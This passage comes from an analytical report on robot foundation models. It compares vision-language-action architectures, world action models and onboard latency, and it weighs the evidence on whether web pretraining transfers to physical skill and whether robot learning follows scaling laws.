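| Output | Commands for 35 degrees of freedom in the upper body | Chunks of 16 actions |
| Computer | Two low-power graphics processors on the robot | A data-centre graphics card in NVIDIA's timing tests |

In both systems, the VLM reads the camera images and the instruction and passes on lists of numbers rather than text. Engineers can therefore train the two networks together, using errors in the movement to adjust the VLM as well. GR00T N1's fast network uses flow matching with four steps, compared with ten in π0. It generates a chunk of 16 actions in about 64 milliseconds. At 120 Hz, those actions last 133 milliseconds, so the next chunk is ready before the current one runs out.

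Because the fast controller runs at a higher rate than the VLM, it works from old guidance. Helix issues a command every 5 milliseconds, but the VLM's latest output may be more than 100 milliseconds old. Figure reproduced this delay in training so that the controller would learn to work with it. If someone changes the instruction in the middle of a reach, the hand keeps following the old instruction until the VLM has processed the new one.

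Humanoids often need another layer of control for balance. *CLIFT* (2026) adapted a version of Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device to a Unitree G1 humanoid. This VLA set joint angles for the arms and hands, but for the legs it set only a walking velocity and a direction to face. A separate controller, trained with reinforcement learning, converted these outputs into commands for every joint and kept the robot upright. The VLA planned movements in 1.6-second chunks and received new images only after the robot had finished each chunk. An object drifting at 10 cm a second would move 16 cm in that time. The balance controller runs throughout, so the robot should stay on its feet even when its hand misses the object.

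### World models that produce actions

All the designs above get their general knowledge from a model of language, or of language and images. Rival designs get it from a world model, often an adapted video generator, which predicts what will happen next in a scene. A network that can predict how a towel crumples when someone pulls a corner has learned something about cloth that captions leave out. This may answer Chen and colleagues' objection to training on captioned photographs.

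A predicted video contains no motor commands, so engineers need a way to derive them from it. UniPi, a 2023 system, generated a video of the task being done and used a second network to infer which movement would lead from each frame to the next. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) instead receives a photograph of the desired result, predicts the outcomes of many candidate movements and executes the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the photograph. Its world model learned from video without any text. Choosing a movement took about 16 seconds.

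The newer world action models predict future video and the robot's movements together. Kadam and Parsa cite several, including Cosmos Policy, which fine-tunes a video model for robot control. One of the largest is DreamZero, which NVIDIA researchers introduced in *World Action Models Are Zero-Shot Policies* (2026). It has 14 billion parameters and, after much work to speed it up, generates about seven chunks a second on data-centre hardware. NVIDIA's GR00T N2, the successor to the two-speed GR00T N1, is also a world action model.

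These models can predict a future that looks convincing but is physically wrong, such as a grasp that holds in the video but slips in reality. They also spend much of their computing power on video that nobody will watch. *Event-Aligned Visual Action Reasoning for World Action Models* (2026) cites one paper on whether the robot needs to imagine the future while it works, and another on whether editing a single image would do as well as generating a video. The first, Fast-WAM, kept video prediction during training but skipped it during operation, and lost little performance. If that result holds up, the main benefit of video prediction comes from what the network learns in training, and robots can get most of it without generating video during operation.

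### General models above a separate controller

Google's robot models show how the layers fit together, and how the top layer has since moved into the company's general-purpose model. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced a VLA and a VLM. The VLM, for "embodied reasoning" (ER), located objects in three dimensions, pointed to places to grasp them and wrote code. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) kept both models and added a training mechanism that let the VLA learn from recordings of several kinds of robot.

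In July 2026 Google expanded the reasoning model's role. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes how Gemini Robotics ER 2 observes the room, plans the steps, sends each one to the VLA and tracks progress until the task is finished. Such tasks last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The VLA controls the whole of Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid, including a hand with 22 degrees of freedom that can tie knots, though Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, list "tool orchestration" among the model's main advances. The model calls the VLA as one of its tools, much as a chatbot might call a calculator.

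This divides the work as SayCan does, but avoids two of its weaknesses. The planner can give the VLA instructions in ordinary language instead of choosing from a list of ready-made skills. It also monitors the results, so it can try again after a failure. ER 2 can also stop the robot when a person comes too close.

Three months later Google showed that a general model could perform some tasks without the VLA. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) gives the prompt used to have Argon stand a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin inside it. The model received a picture from a camera on the arm's wrist. Software had marked the picture with a grid of 2 cm squares, the gripper's position and the line along which its jaws would close. Argon replied with short commands such as "grasp" at a given position and angle, or "place until contact". Conventional software turned each command into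 joint movements, and Argon then received a new picture.

The model is prompted to decide in advance how closely to supervise the work. A simple job takes 2 to 4 calls to the model, and a delicate one takes 8 to 20. Much of the skill lies outside the model, in the grid, the calibrated camera and the routine that stops the arm when it meets resistance. With a more complicated robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, Argon built a simulated pedal bin and practised stepping on its pedal before trying the real one.

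Rao also describes Argon directing a video world model, Gemini Omni. Argon wrote timed instructions, inspected the resulting frames and revised its instructions over 33 steps, until a pair of simulated hands had arranged letter tiles to spell "ARGON". No robot moved, and to use this method on a real robot, Google would still need a way to turn the frames into motor commands.

Gemini 4 Hydrogen followed on 12 November. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, presents it as a "daily driver for agentic workflows", which are multi-step jobs of any kind that a model carries out with software tools. It has also absorbed the specialised skills of ER 2, as Hunt (2026) reports in *Google Adds Gemini 4 Neon With Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 58 Score*, and it outperforms ER 2 on tests of spatial reasoning. On an Artificial Analysis benchmark of eight tabletop tasks with a real arm, including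 pouring a drink, it scored 58, close to Argon's result, at a lower cost per token. With software from Google, Hydrogen can also install, calibrate and test a newly connected arm in about ten minutes.

Google had released a new VLA two days before Hydrogen. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable, and Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertises control of a humanoid's balance as it steps, squats and bends. So by late 2026 Google had moved robot reasoning into its general model but was still developing a specialised model for movement. The one-development reading predicts the move to a general model, but the continued work on a specialised model fits the borrowed-component reading better.

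Robot makers have also used other companies' models for the reasoning layer. In March 2024 Figure demonstrated a humanoid on which an OpenAI model handled conversation and chose which learned behaviour to run, while Figure's own networks controlled the hands at 200 Hz. Figure ended the partnership in February 2025, the same month it announced Helix, which uses a VLM whose weights anyone can download. That Figure could replace OpenAI's model so quickly suggests that the reasoning layer was not what limited its robots.

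The evidence for xAI is weaker. Elon Musk, who runs both xAI and Tesla, said in 2025 that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would work with Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. Having a chatbot speak for a robot is much easier than having it move the robot, so a partnership like this is weak evidence of convergence unless the companies specify which of the robot's commands come from the language model.

### Latency and onboard computers

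Large models are slow on a robot mainly because the chip normally has to read all of the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. At two bytes each, the 55 billion parameters of the largest RT-2 take up 110 gigabytes. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a robot computer that went on sale in 2025, reads 273 gigabytes a second. Each token would therefore take at least 0.4 seconds, and an eight-token movement more than three seconds. π0's VLM takes up about 6 gigabytes, which the same computer could read in 22 milliseconds and would need to read only once per chunk. Engineers can shorten these times by storing the parameters less precisely, but this may make the model less accurate.

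Power is also limited. Physical Intelligence timed π0 on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card that can draw 450 watts. At that rate, the card alone would drain a humanoid's 2 kWh battery in under four and a half hours.

Running the model in a data centre avoids both problems but adds a delay. The first Gemini Robotics VLA had its main network in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot. *Gemini Robotics* reports that Google cut the main network's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds, and that the full path from camera image to action chunk took about 250 milliseconds. Because each chunk contained several actions, the robot still received commands at 50 Hz. But a hand moving at half a metre a second travels 12.5 cm in 250 milliseconds. A robot can therefore receive commands at a high rate and still react slowly. A developer who quotes only the command rate leaves out the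 delay, which matters when something unexpected happens.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* describes a VLA that runs entirely on the robot, for use without an internet connection. Google says fewer than 200 examples are enough to adapt it to a new robot body. Google's largest models still run in the data centre, so a robot that loses its connection can move but can't use its best planner.

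### Which designs depend on language pretraining

| Design | Rate | What language pretraining contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner (SayCan) | One choice per skill | The choice of steps, but not the movements |
| Actions as tokens (RT-2) | 1 to 5 Hz | The network that produces the movements |
| Flow matching (π0) | 50 Hz, with a new look every half-second | Understanding of the scene and instruction |
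| Two speeds (Helix, GR00T N1) | 120 to 200 Hz, with guidance at 7 to 10 Hz | The slow half |
| World action model (DreamZero) | About 7 chunks a second | Mainly the reading of the instruction |
| General model with motion commands (Argon) | 2 to 20 calls per task | Nearly everything except the motion software |
| Balance controller (as in CLIFT) | Continuous | Nothing |

Flow matching does not need a language model. Black and colleagues also trained a 470-million-parameter version of π0 without a pretrained VLM. It beat both OpenVLA and Octo on tasks from its training data, although OpenVLA had 7 billion parameters and started from a pretrained VLM. Producing actions one at a time as tokens put OpenVLA at a disadvantage. The small π0 followed instructions less accurately than the full one, but it was also a seventh of the size, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of language pretraining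 from that of scale.

By December 2026, SayCan's fixed list of skills and RT-2's method of outputting one movement at a time as tokens were outdated, but no single design had replaced them. Google's most capable specialised robot model is a VLA. NVIDIA is moving its humanoid models from a VLM to a video model. General models such as Astra, Argon and Hydrogen can now control a robot arm using a handful of motion commands, as long as the task doesn't need fast responses.

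NVIDIA's change of direction makes it harder to say whether language models and robotics are converging. If world action models overtake VLAs, robotics will still depend on large pretrained networks, the chips that train them and the companies that can afford them. But how robots move would then depend more on progress in video generation than on progress in language models, and a monitoring program that tracked only language models would miss that progress.

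## Does knowledge from text and images become physical skill?

A vision-language model (VLM) is trained on pictures of frying pans and text about them, but not on lifting them. If its knowledge still makes a robot better at lifting pans, progress in language models should carry over to robots, as we would expect if the two fields are part of one development. If it only helps the robot recognise the pan, the VLM is just a component that robotics has adopted from another field.

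Suppose someone tells a robot to put the cast-iron pan in the sink. The robot's policy has to work out what the person wants, find the right pan and a good place to grip it, and then lift a heavy, lopsided object without dropping it. Web knowledge might help with any of these steps, and a success rate alone does not show which.

RT-2 provided the first well-known evidence for transfer in 2023. It could respond to objects and instructions that were absent from its robot recordings because its VLM had been trained on web data that included them. However, it did not learn new movements from that data. Chen and colleagues point to failures in the RT-2 paper's appendix in which the robot approached the right object and then lost control of it, for example when a pen rolled. Brohan and colleagues attributed the lack of new movements to the robot data, which limited the robot's physical skills.

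*From Intention to Execution* (2025) measured the same gap by scoring a policy's intention separately from its success. Most policies built on VLMs had the right intention in 80% to 100% of unfamiliar tests but completed far fewer of the tasks. Versions of Octo, which has no pretrained VLM, had the right intention a little more than half the time. Pretraining on web data therefore seems to help a good deal with understanding a task and choosing what to do.

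### Taking the web data away

Physical Intelligence tested the value of web data directly in *π0.5* (2025). The company trained π0.5 on about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes, together with recordings from other robots, descriptions of the steps in each chore, and web data (captioned images, questions about images, and the locations of objects in images). It then retrained the model repeatedly, leaving out one type of data each time, and tested each version in mock homes that were not in the training data.

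Removing the web data made no statistically significant difference to performance on four whole chores, such as putting dishes in the sink and making a bed, while removing the recordings from other robots significantly reduced it. But when the researchers asked for particular objects on a kitchen counter, the version without web data did significantly worse on kinds of object missing from the robot recordings.

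Another test isolated planning by using the same full π0.5 model for movement in every version and varying only the model that chose the next step. Performance fell significantly when the planning model had trained without web data, and the loss can only have come from worse choices. But general knowledge was not enough on its own, since GPT-4, which had no robot training, was the worst planner in the comparison.

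These results fit the borrowed-component reading, but the chores are a weak test of movement. Each policy had 40 trials, ten per chore. With pass-or-fail scoring and a success rate near 80%, the margin of error on the difference between two policies would have been about 18 percentage points. The partial-credit scoring used here narrows that margin, but the trials could still have missed a modest benefit.

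The version without web data also started from a pretrained VLM, so it had already learned from the web. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of continuing to train the model on web data during robot training. Part of that benefit may come from keeping the model from forgetting what it had already learned.

### Changing only the VLM

The VLM4VLA experiments by Zhang and colleagues compared robot policies that started from different VLMs. Every policy had the same training data and the same simple action module, which added less than 1% to the number of parameters. The researchers ran 1,000 sequences of five tasks in the Calvin simulator and 24 trials in each of four scenes in the SimplerEnv simulator. For some VLMs, they also trained a version from random parameter values, and versions with one part of the VLM frozen so that robot training could not change it.

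| Version of the policy | Qwen2.5-VL 3B, Calvin (tasks out of 5) | Qwen2.5-VL 3B, SimplerEnv | PaliGemma, Calvin (tasks out of 5) | PaliGemma, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then fully retrained | 3.86 | 48.0% | 3.51 | 55.3% |
| No pretraining | 1.38 | 15.8% | 1.13 | 14.5% |
| Image encoder frozen | 2.86 | 24.0% | 0.50 | 13.3% |
| Word embeddings frozen | 3.85 | 46.9% | 3.49 | 52.3% |

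Pretraining roughly tripled the scores. This is strong evidence that robots benefit from web data, but it does not show how much of the benefit comes from knowledge of language. A network that starts from random values has to learn to see from robot recordings alone, so a network pretrained only on images might have closed much of the gap.

The results for the frozen versions are more surprising. A VLM's image encoder turns a picture into numbers for the language model. When PaliGemma's web-trained encoder was frozen, the policy completed fewer Calvin tasks than a version with no pretraining. Freezing the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision is the main bottleneck and that the language side matters less. The second conclusion has weaker support than the first, because the language model's other layers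 could still change.

*From Pixels to Actions* (2026) used a different action module and also found that the image encoder mattered most. On LIBERO, a common set of simulated tabletop tasks, a policy with a frozen Qwen3-VL model succeeded 79.5% of the time. Retraining the image encoder as well raised that to 89.2%, and retraining everything raised it only to 90.8%.

One explanation is that simulated pictures look different from web photographs. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a VLM to predict movements from recordings of real robots, then built a policy with the encoder frozen. Success in SimplerEnv rose from 27.6% to 45.7% when the encoder could change during the extra training, but only to 28.0% when it could not. The encoder had apparently lacked information about control that even realistic photographs did not supply.

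Better answers to questions about space did not lead to better movement either. The researchers fine-tuned VLMs on skills that seem useful to a robot, such as pointing to a location or judging distance. One dataset improved a VLM's pointing by about 20%, but the resulting policy scored slightly lower on Calvin than the one built from the original VLM. All seven fine-tuned VLMs in this comparison produced slightly worse policies than the originals.

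Other experiments give more support to the one-development reading. *VLANeXt Family* (2026) found that more capable VLMs generally made better policies. Qwen3-VL 4B beat the 2B version, which in turn beat two older 3B models. But in *FASTer* (2025), the ranking of VLMs changed with the tokeniser, which turns movements into tokens. With Physical Intelligence's FAST tokeniser, PaliGemma was the best of the VLMs tested on LIBERO, at 93.5%, and InternVL3.5 2B was the worst, at 79.4%. With a new tokeniser, InternVL rose to 96.7% and became the best. An experiment that changes only the VLM also tests how well that VLM suits the action module, so a ranking is persuasive only if it holds for several modules.

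### Where the movements come from

If web data contributes little to movement, robot data should contribute a lot. Toyota Research Institute ran the most careful test of this. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) compared specialists trained on one task each with a policy that was pretrained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on each test task. The pretraining data came to about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 tasks that the institute recorded itself.

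The comparison covered 1,800 runs on real two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Each policy had 50 real runs or 200 simulated runs per task in each set of conditions. The policies ran in random order, and the operators of the real robots did not know which one they were testing. The operators used an overlaid photograph to put the objects back in the same places each time.

Under normal conditions, the fine-tuned policy was significantly better than the specialist on 3 of 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data. When the team changed the lighting, camera positions, colours and textures, it was better on 10 of the 16. Pretraining therefore helped more when the test differed from the demonstrations.

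The team also tried five long tasks on real robots, such as coring and slicing an apple, none of which were in the pretraining data. The pretrained policy got significantly further than the specialist on four of them, but completed only two significantly more often. It did better at setting a breakfast table with 15% of the demonstrations than the specialist did with all of them. Across the experiments, the team estimates that pretraining cut the task-specific data needed by a factor of three to five.

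Without fine-tuning, however, the pretrained policy was often no better than the specialists, and on some real tasks it was worse. On one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in only a third of its runs, and in 89 of 200 the robot never left its starting position. The team also found a data-processing error after the main tests. A smaller check suggested that the error had made little difference under normal conditions and had, if anything, made the pretrained policy perform worse when conditions changed.

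Both kinds of policy in this study used CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions. Neither contained a language model that generates text, so the study does not measure the value of one, although people could easily cite it that way. Because the specialists had the same web knowledge as the pretrained policy, the pretrained policy's advantage came from training on other robot tasks. Robotics can therefore make substantial progress on movement without any improvement in language models.

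A comparison with an actual VLA is harder to interpret. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) compares π0 and two other VLAs with ACT, a specialist that uses no language, on a real two-armed robot. π0 adapted best to new objects and positions, while ACT was the steadiest under familiar conditions. But π0 was built on a pretrained VLM and also trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot recordings, and Toyota's results suggest that the recordings alone could explain much of its advantage.

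### What robot training does to language ability

Networks often lose old abilities when they train on narrow new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. VLAs are at particular risk because they can often learn the movements in robot recordings without using the language instructions. If every recording that shows a closed drawer also shows the robot opening it, a VLA can predict the movement from the image alone.

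*LangForce* (2026) compared a policy that never received the instruction with a version that did. On two large collections of real robot recordings, the prediction error was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. The instructions carried some information, but the policy could fit most of the data without them. In a simulator where the scenes looked different, the version without instructions almost never succeeded.

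*Colosseum V2* (2026) changed the instructions given to trained policies. On two-armed tasks, rewording the request reduced π0.5's success rate by 64% relative to its normal level. Removing the request reduced it by 72%, substituting the instruction for another task by 88%, and using random English words by 91%. π0.5 was using its instructions, since wrong ones lowered its success rate more than having none. But modern language models recognise paraphrases easily, and rewording the request did almost as much harm as removing it, which suggests that much of the VLM's flexibility with language had not carried over to the robot's movements.

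A policy that ignores language can still score well on an ordinary benchmark, where each scene may have only one sensible task. *LangGap* (2026) instead sets several possible tasks in an identical scene. If there are four, a policy that ignores the instruction can succeed at most a quarter of the time. Success ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the task when the instruction named a different object, and was always 0% when it named a different target. *LangGap* confirmed that each task was physically possible in the simulator, but the policy may never have learned the movement to the new target, so the zeros do not prove that it misunderstood the words.

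Developers try to prevent forgetting by limiting what robot training can change. *Beyond Data Scaling* describes VLAct, a project that trained the VLM Qwen3-VL 4B on open recordings from several robots. The researchers froze the image encoder and the lower half of the language model, and mixed captioned images into the training. They also trained the VLM with three different action modules at once. In a pilot experiment, a VLM trained with only one module had worked well with that module but poorly with others.

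The team then discarded those modules, attached a new one and fine-tuned the whole policy on the test tasks, as it did for an ordinary Qwen3-VL. On LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered conditions, VLAct succeeded 82.6% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the ordinary model. When camera positions were altered, VLAct succeeded 73.9% of the time and the ordinary model 47.0%. Freezing the encoder and lower layers during the robot training contributed 3.7 points on LIBERO-Plus.

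That seems to conflict with the finding that the image encoder has to change, but VLAct's encoder could still adapt during the final fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues allowed the same thing, freezing the encoder in the earlier step lowered performance by only 3.1 points. VLAct's wider range of tests may also have depended on visual abilities that narrow robot training would have damaged.

VLAct also improved movement on real robots. On four short tasks, including stacking cubes and putting a pen in a cup, the average success rate rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. On two-armed tasks, such as folding trousers, it rose from 44% to 72%. These averages are based on ten trials per task. The comparison model had no robot pretraining, so the gains reflect both the robot data and the training method, not better preservation alone.

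Language was the exception. When LIBERO-Plus reworded the instructions, VLAct succeeded 81.5% of the time and the ordinary Qwen3-VL policy 87.0%. Captions may help a model keep its ability to describe a scene but do little to preserve its understanding of reworded commands.

Robot training could also improve a general model, which would support the one-development reading. Zhang and colleagues trained a VLM on 667,000 questions and answers that other researchers had made from 176,000 real robot recordings. This raised the VLM's score on the dataset's own test by 60%. That is transfer from robot data to a VLM, but the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions. Gemini 4 Hydrogen combines general and robot-reasoning abilities, but that does not show that either improves the other. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of a general model, one with robot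 data and one with the same amount of extra web data, and compare them on tasks unrelated to robots.

### Can a success rate separate meaning from physics?

Chen and colleagues argue that rising success rates cannot show that a VLM's knowledge has become physical skill. Their argument has six premises.

1. A VLA does two jobs. It interprets the scene and the instruction, and it chooses movements that suit the physical situation.
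2. A skill is physical only if it holds up when the physics changes and the meaning does not. "Lift the cup" means the same thing whether the cup is full or empty, but the two cups need different forces.
3. Captioned images do not show the results of movements, so a VLM cannot learn weight or friction from them.
4. A success rate combines both jobs in one number, so a rise does not reveal its cause.
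5. Researchers call an object new if it is missing from the robot recordings, although the VLM may have seen it many times on the web. Even a real improvement could therefore have come from either source.
6. Benchmarks include only instructions that the robot can carry out. They cannot reveal whether robot training has destroyed the VLM's ability to recognise an impossible or unsafe request.

Chen and colleagues write the assumption that they think researchers are making as follows:

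π(a | z_sem, z_phys) ≈ π(a | z_sem)

Here π is the policy, a is the action, z_sem is what the VLM extracts about meaning, and z_phys is the physical context, such as weight and friction. The formula means that the policy would act in about the same way if it were given only the meaning, without the physical context. If that were true, a better VLM would be enough to make a better robot. The paper argues that current tests cannot show whether the formula holds, and does not claim to have disproved it.

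The third premise is the weakest. Web text contains many facts about physics, such as that cast iron is heavy and wet soap is slippery, and a photograph often shows what something is made of. A VLM can therefore make a reasonable guess about an ordinary object, but not about one that is much heavier than it looks. The premise also describes a VLM before robot training, which uses recordings that do show the results of movements. Zhang and colleagues' encoder experiment suggests that this training changes what the VLM extracts from an image.

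The best reply to the fourth premise is that researchers do not have to rely on success rates. *From Intention to Execution* scored intention separately, and Physical Intelligence changed π0.5's planner while keeping its movements the same. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* tested a policy in LIBERO after moving the camera. The policy succeeded only 48.5% of the time from the new viewpoints, but adjusting about 4,000 parameters in its image processing raised that to 87.1%. An adjustment that small is unlikely to have taught the policy new movements, so the earlier failures probably came from errors in locating objects.

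These experiments answer much of the objection about understanding and choosing, but much less of it about execution, because none of them changed an object's weight or friction while keeping its appearance the same. A robot that reaches for the right cup and drops it may have gripped it in the wrong place or with the wrong force. The one-development and borrowed-component readings also differ most on execution.

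### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would train three policies on the same robot recordings, starting from a large VLM, a smaller VLM of the same family, and a network pretrained on images without language. Repeating the comparison with a second action module would test whether the result depended on how well a particular VLM and module worked together. The robot would need to control the force of its grip to act on anything it inferred about weight.

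Chen and colleagues suggest using properties that people can describe but cannot see, as in "the heavier cup". The test objects would be cups that look identical, some of them weighted. In half the runs, the instruction would mention that the cup was heavy. The researchers would record separately whether the robot chose the right cup, gripped it in a sensible place and lifted it without slipping. They would count only the first attempt, because a failed attempt could teach the robot the cup's weight. In other runs, they would change the wording and the cup's appearance but not its weight, to measure understanding on its own.

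Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy with the small VLM lifts the heavy cup 40% of the time whether or not the instruction mentions its weight. The policy with the large VLM also succeeds 40% of the time without the hint, but 65% of the time with it. This would mean that, with the better language model, the hint improved the robot's movement, as the one-development reading predicts. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% probability at the usual 5% threshold would take about 120 runs in each of the four conditions, or 480 in total, which is roughly a quarter of the number Toyota carried out on real robots.

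If the borrowed-component reading is right, the large VLM will make the robot better at choosing the right cup but not at lifting it, and only more recordings of robots handling heavy objects would improve the lifting.

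## Does robot learning scale as language models did?

If robots get better at lifting mainly by learning from recordings of lifting, their progress depends on how much an extra hour of recording improves their performance. As developers of language models added text, parameters and computing power, the error in predicting the next token fell along a smooth curve, so they could estimate how good a large model would be before training it. Several robotics companies now report similar curves.

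### What a scaling law would make possible

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the resources that went into training it. For data, the usual form is a power law:

E = aD^(−b)

E is the error on examples the model did not see in training, D is the amount of data, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their results. Multiplying the data by k multiplies the error by k^(−b), so halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data. That is about ten times as much if b = 0.3, and 1,024 times as much if b = 0.1.

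As an invented example, suppose b = 0.3 and the error is 0.40 after training on 1,000 hours of recordings. The error then falls to 0.20 at 10,000 hours, 0.10 at 100,000 and 0.05 at a million. A developer who had trained models on the two smallest datasets could predict the error at 100,000 hours before collecting that much data.

Forecasters who knew the exponent and how fast the data were growing could predict when the error would fall, without having to guess when someone will come up with a better method. A company that has 270,000 hours of data and adds 10,000 a week would need another 243 weeks, or nearly five years, to multiply its data by ten and halve its error. The forecast fails if the curve bends outside the measured range, and it is of little use if a lower error does not make a better robot.

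### What the experiments varied and found

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, give the most detailed curve. They trained a VLA on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of egocentric video, which people record with a camera on their head while they work. Software estimated the positions of 21 points on the hand and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. The researchers then measured how well each model predicted the movements in 2,000 recordings that it had not seen. The average squared error, L, followed this formula:

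L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

The paper gives D in hours, but the predicted error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. The fit is very close (R² = 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but it uses only five data points.

Under this formula, each doubling of the data lowers the error by the same amount, about 0.002, whereas under a power law it would lower the error by the same proportion. The formula reaches zero error at about 3 million hours, which is impossible in practice, so the error must start falling more slowly before then. Within the measured range of 1,000 to 20,000 hours, a power law with b of about 0.16 would differ from the formula by no more than about 3%. At a million hours, the power law would predict an error two and a half times as large, so the measurements are of little use for forecasting that far ahead.

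Zheng and colleagues report no evidence of diminishing returns. The gain from each doubling of the data does not shrink, but by their formula, an extra hour adds only a twentieth as much at 20,000 hours as at 1,000.

Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported a power law relating pretraining data to error in November 2025. The company pretrained models on subsets of its 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces, then fine-tuned each one on 16 sets of tasks. More pretraining data lowered the error on all 16. The company says it can use the law to predict performance at a billion recorded movements, but the paper's text gives no exponent, so readers cannot calculate how much data it would take to halve the error again.

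*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a VLA pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of real trajectories, which people recorded with handheld grippers rather than robots. Limited computing power restricted the scaling experiments to about 20,000 hours, so they do not directly test the range from 20,000 to 100,000 hours. Xiaomi then tested the models on four household tasks, such as putting away shoes, using objects and places absent from the training data.

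*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) varied only the amount of human video and kept the robot data, the number of training steps and the demonstrations of the final tasks the same.

| | What varied | Range | Prediction error | Results on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EgoScale* | Human video | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Fell by a fixed amount per doubling | Average score on five tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.71 |
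| GEN-0 | Recordings of people and robots handling objects | Subsets of 270,000 hours | Power law | Success rose with more pretraining |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Handheld-gripper recordings | None, then 2,500 to 20,000 hours | Fell with more data | Success rose from 26% to 75% |
| *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* | Human video | None to 7,831 hours | Not part of this test | Success on four tasks rose at every step |

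Four experiments with different data and models had similar results, which is good evidence that more data helps. But most of this evidence comes from companies with a financial interest in that conclusion. NVIDIA, where most of the *EgoScale* team works, sells the chips that larger models need, and Generalist AI raises money to collect more data. Companies also have little reason to publish results that show improvement leveling off.

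Still, more training and more data have not always improved results. Generalist AI's smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, stopped improving as training continued, while its 6- and 7-billion-parameter models kept improving. Earlier work that Zheng and colleagues cite found that robots handled new situations better when demonstrations covered more places and objects, but that extra demonstrations in the same settings soon stopped helping. An hour of demonstrations in a new kitchen therefore helps more than another hour in an old one, a difference that a scaling law based on total hours does not capture.

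The number of parameters seems to matter less than the amount of data. In Xiaomi's tests, doubling the size of the smallest model raised the success rate from 61% to 75%, but doubling it again raised the rate only to 79%. *ScaleVLA* similarly found that results barely changed across VLMs of 2 billion to 32 billion parameters.

### Lower error does not mean a reliable robot

Prediction error measures how far a model's proposed movement is from the recorded one, not whether the robot does the job. If the person in the recording reached around the left side of a mug, a model that reaches around the right side has a large error but may pick up the mug just as well. At the moment of contact, even an error smaller than one that does no harm in mid-air can break a plate.

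Small chances of failure also compound over long tasks. A robot that completes each of 20 steps 97% of the time finishes the whole task 54% of the time, while one that completes each step 99% of the time finishes it 82% of the time. A small improvement in movement can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability.

In *EgoScale*, prediction error and task scores improved together across the five datasets. Xiaomi's results allow a rough estimate of how success itself scales with pretraining. Its robots failed 47% of the time with 2,500 hours of pretraining, 31% with 10,000 and 25% with 20,000. Those rates fit a power law with an exponent of about 0.3, as in the invented example above.

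Three data points from one laboratory cannot establish a scaling law. If the pattern held, the failure rate would be about 15% at 100,000 hours, which Xiaomi could check with the data it already has. Reducing the failure rate to 1% would take about 900 million hours.

Reliability is therefore unlikely to come from more pretraining alone. Recordings of the specific task help much sooner. With an average of less than ten hours of recordings per task, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* succeeded 75% of the time on four new tasks, compared with 40% for π0.5. Generalist AI reached success rates of up to 99% on some tasks, but its best models combined the full pretraining dataset with more than 550 hours of task recordings. Although GEN-0 had improved smoothly with scale, the company later acknowledged that its performance "was not sufficient to be used in commercial settings", according to The Robot Report.

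### How large is the robot data gap?

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review contrasts the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 with the roughly one million episodes in Open X-Embodiment. It also lists 14 trillion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 92,000 episodes for DROID, a robot dataset from several institutions. The contrast is a reasonable warning that robot data is scarce, but the ratio of tokens to episodes is meaningless because a token may be a fragment of a word, while an episode is a whole attempt at a task.

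Converting episodes into tokens requires several choices. Suppose an episode lasts 30 seconds on average.

| How to count a million episodes | Total tokens | How many times larger Llama 3's dataset is |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per episode | 1 million | 15 million |
| RT-2's eight tokens per movement, three movements a second | 720 million | About 21,000 |
| 14 joint and gripper values, 50 times a second | 21 billion | About 700 |
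| The same, plus three cameras at 30 frames a second and 256 tokens per frame | About 710 billion | About 21 |

None of these ratios is the true one. In the last row, thousands of nearly identical camera frames count as new information, and in the first, half a minute of movement counts as no more information than a syllable.

None of the four counts measures variety. DROID's 92,000 episodes cover only 86 tasks, an average of more than a thousand per task. Open X-Embodiment has about 11 times as many episodes, but Stanford lists it as covering 150,000 tasks. The two datasets may define a task differently, so this comparison is rough.

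Stanford's figures also leave out the large private datasets. At 30 seconds per episode, a million episodes come to about 8,300 hours, and Generalist AI already had more than 30 times that in 2025. The company's scaling curves show performance still improving with more data, which suggests that data is still a limit, although the company declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data".

### Where the data could come from

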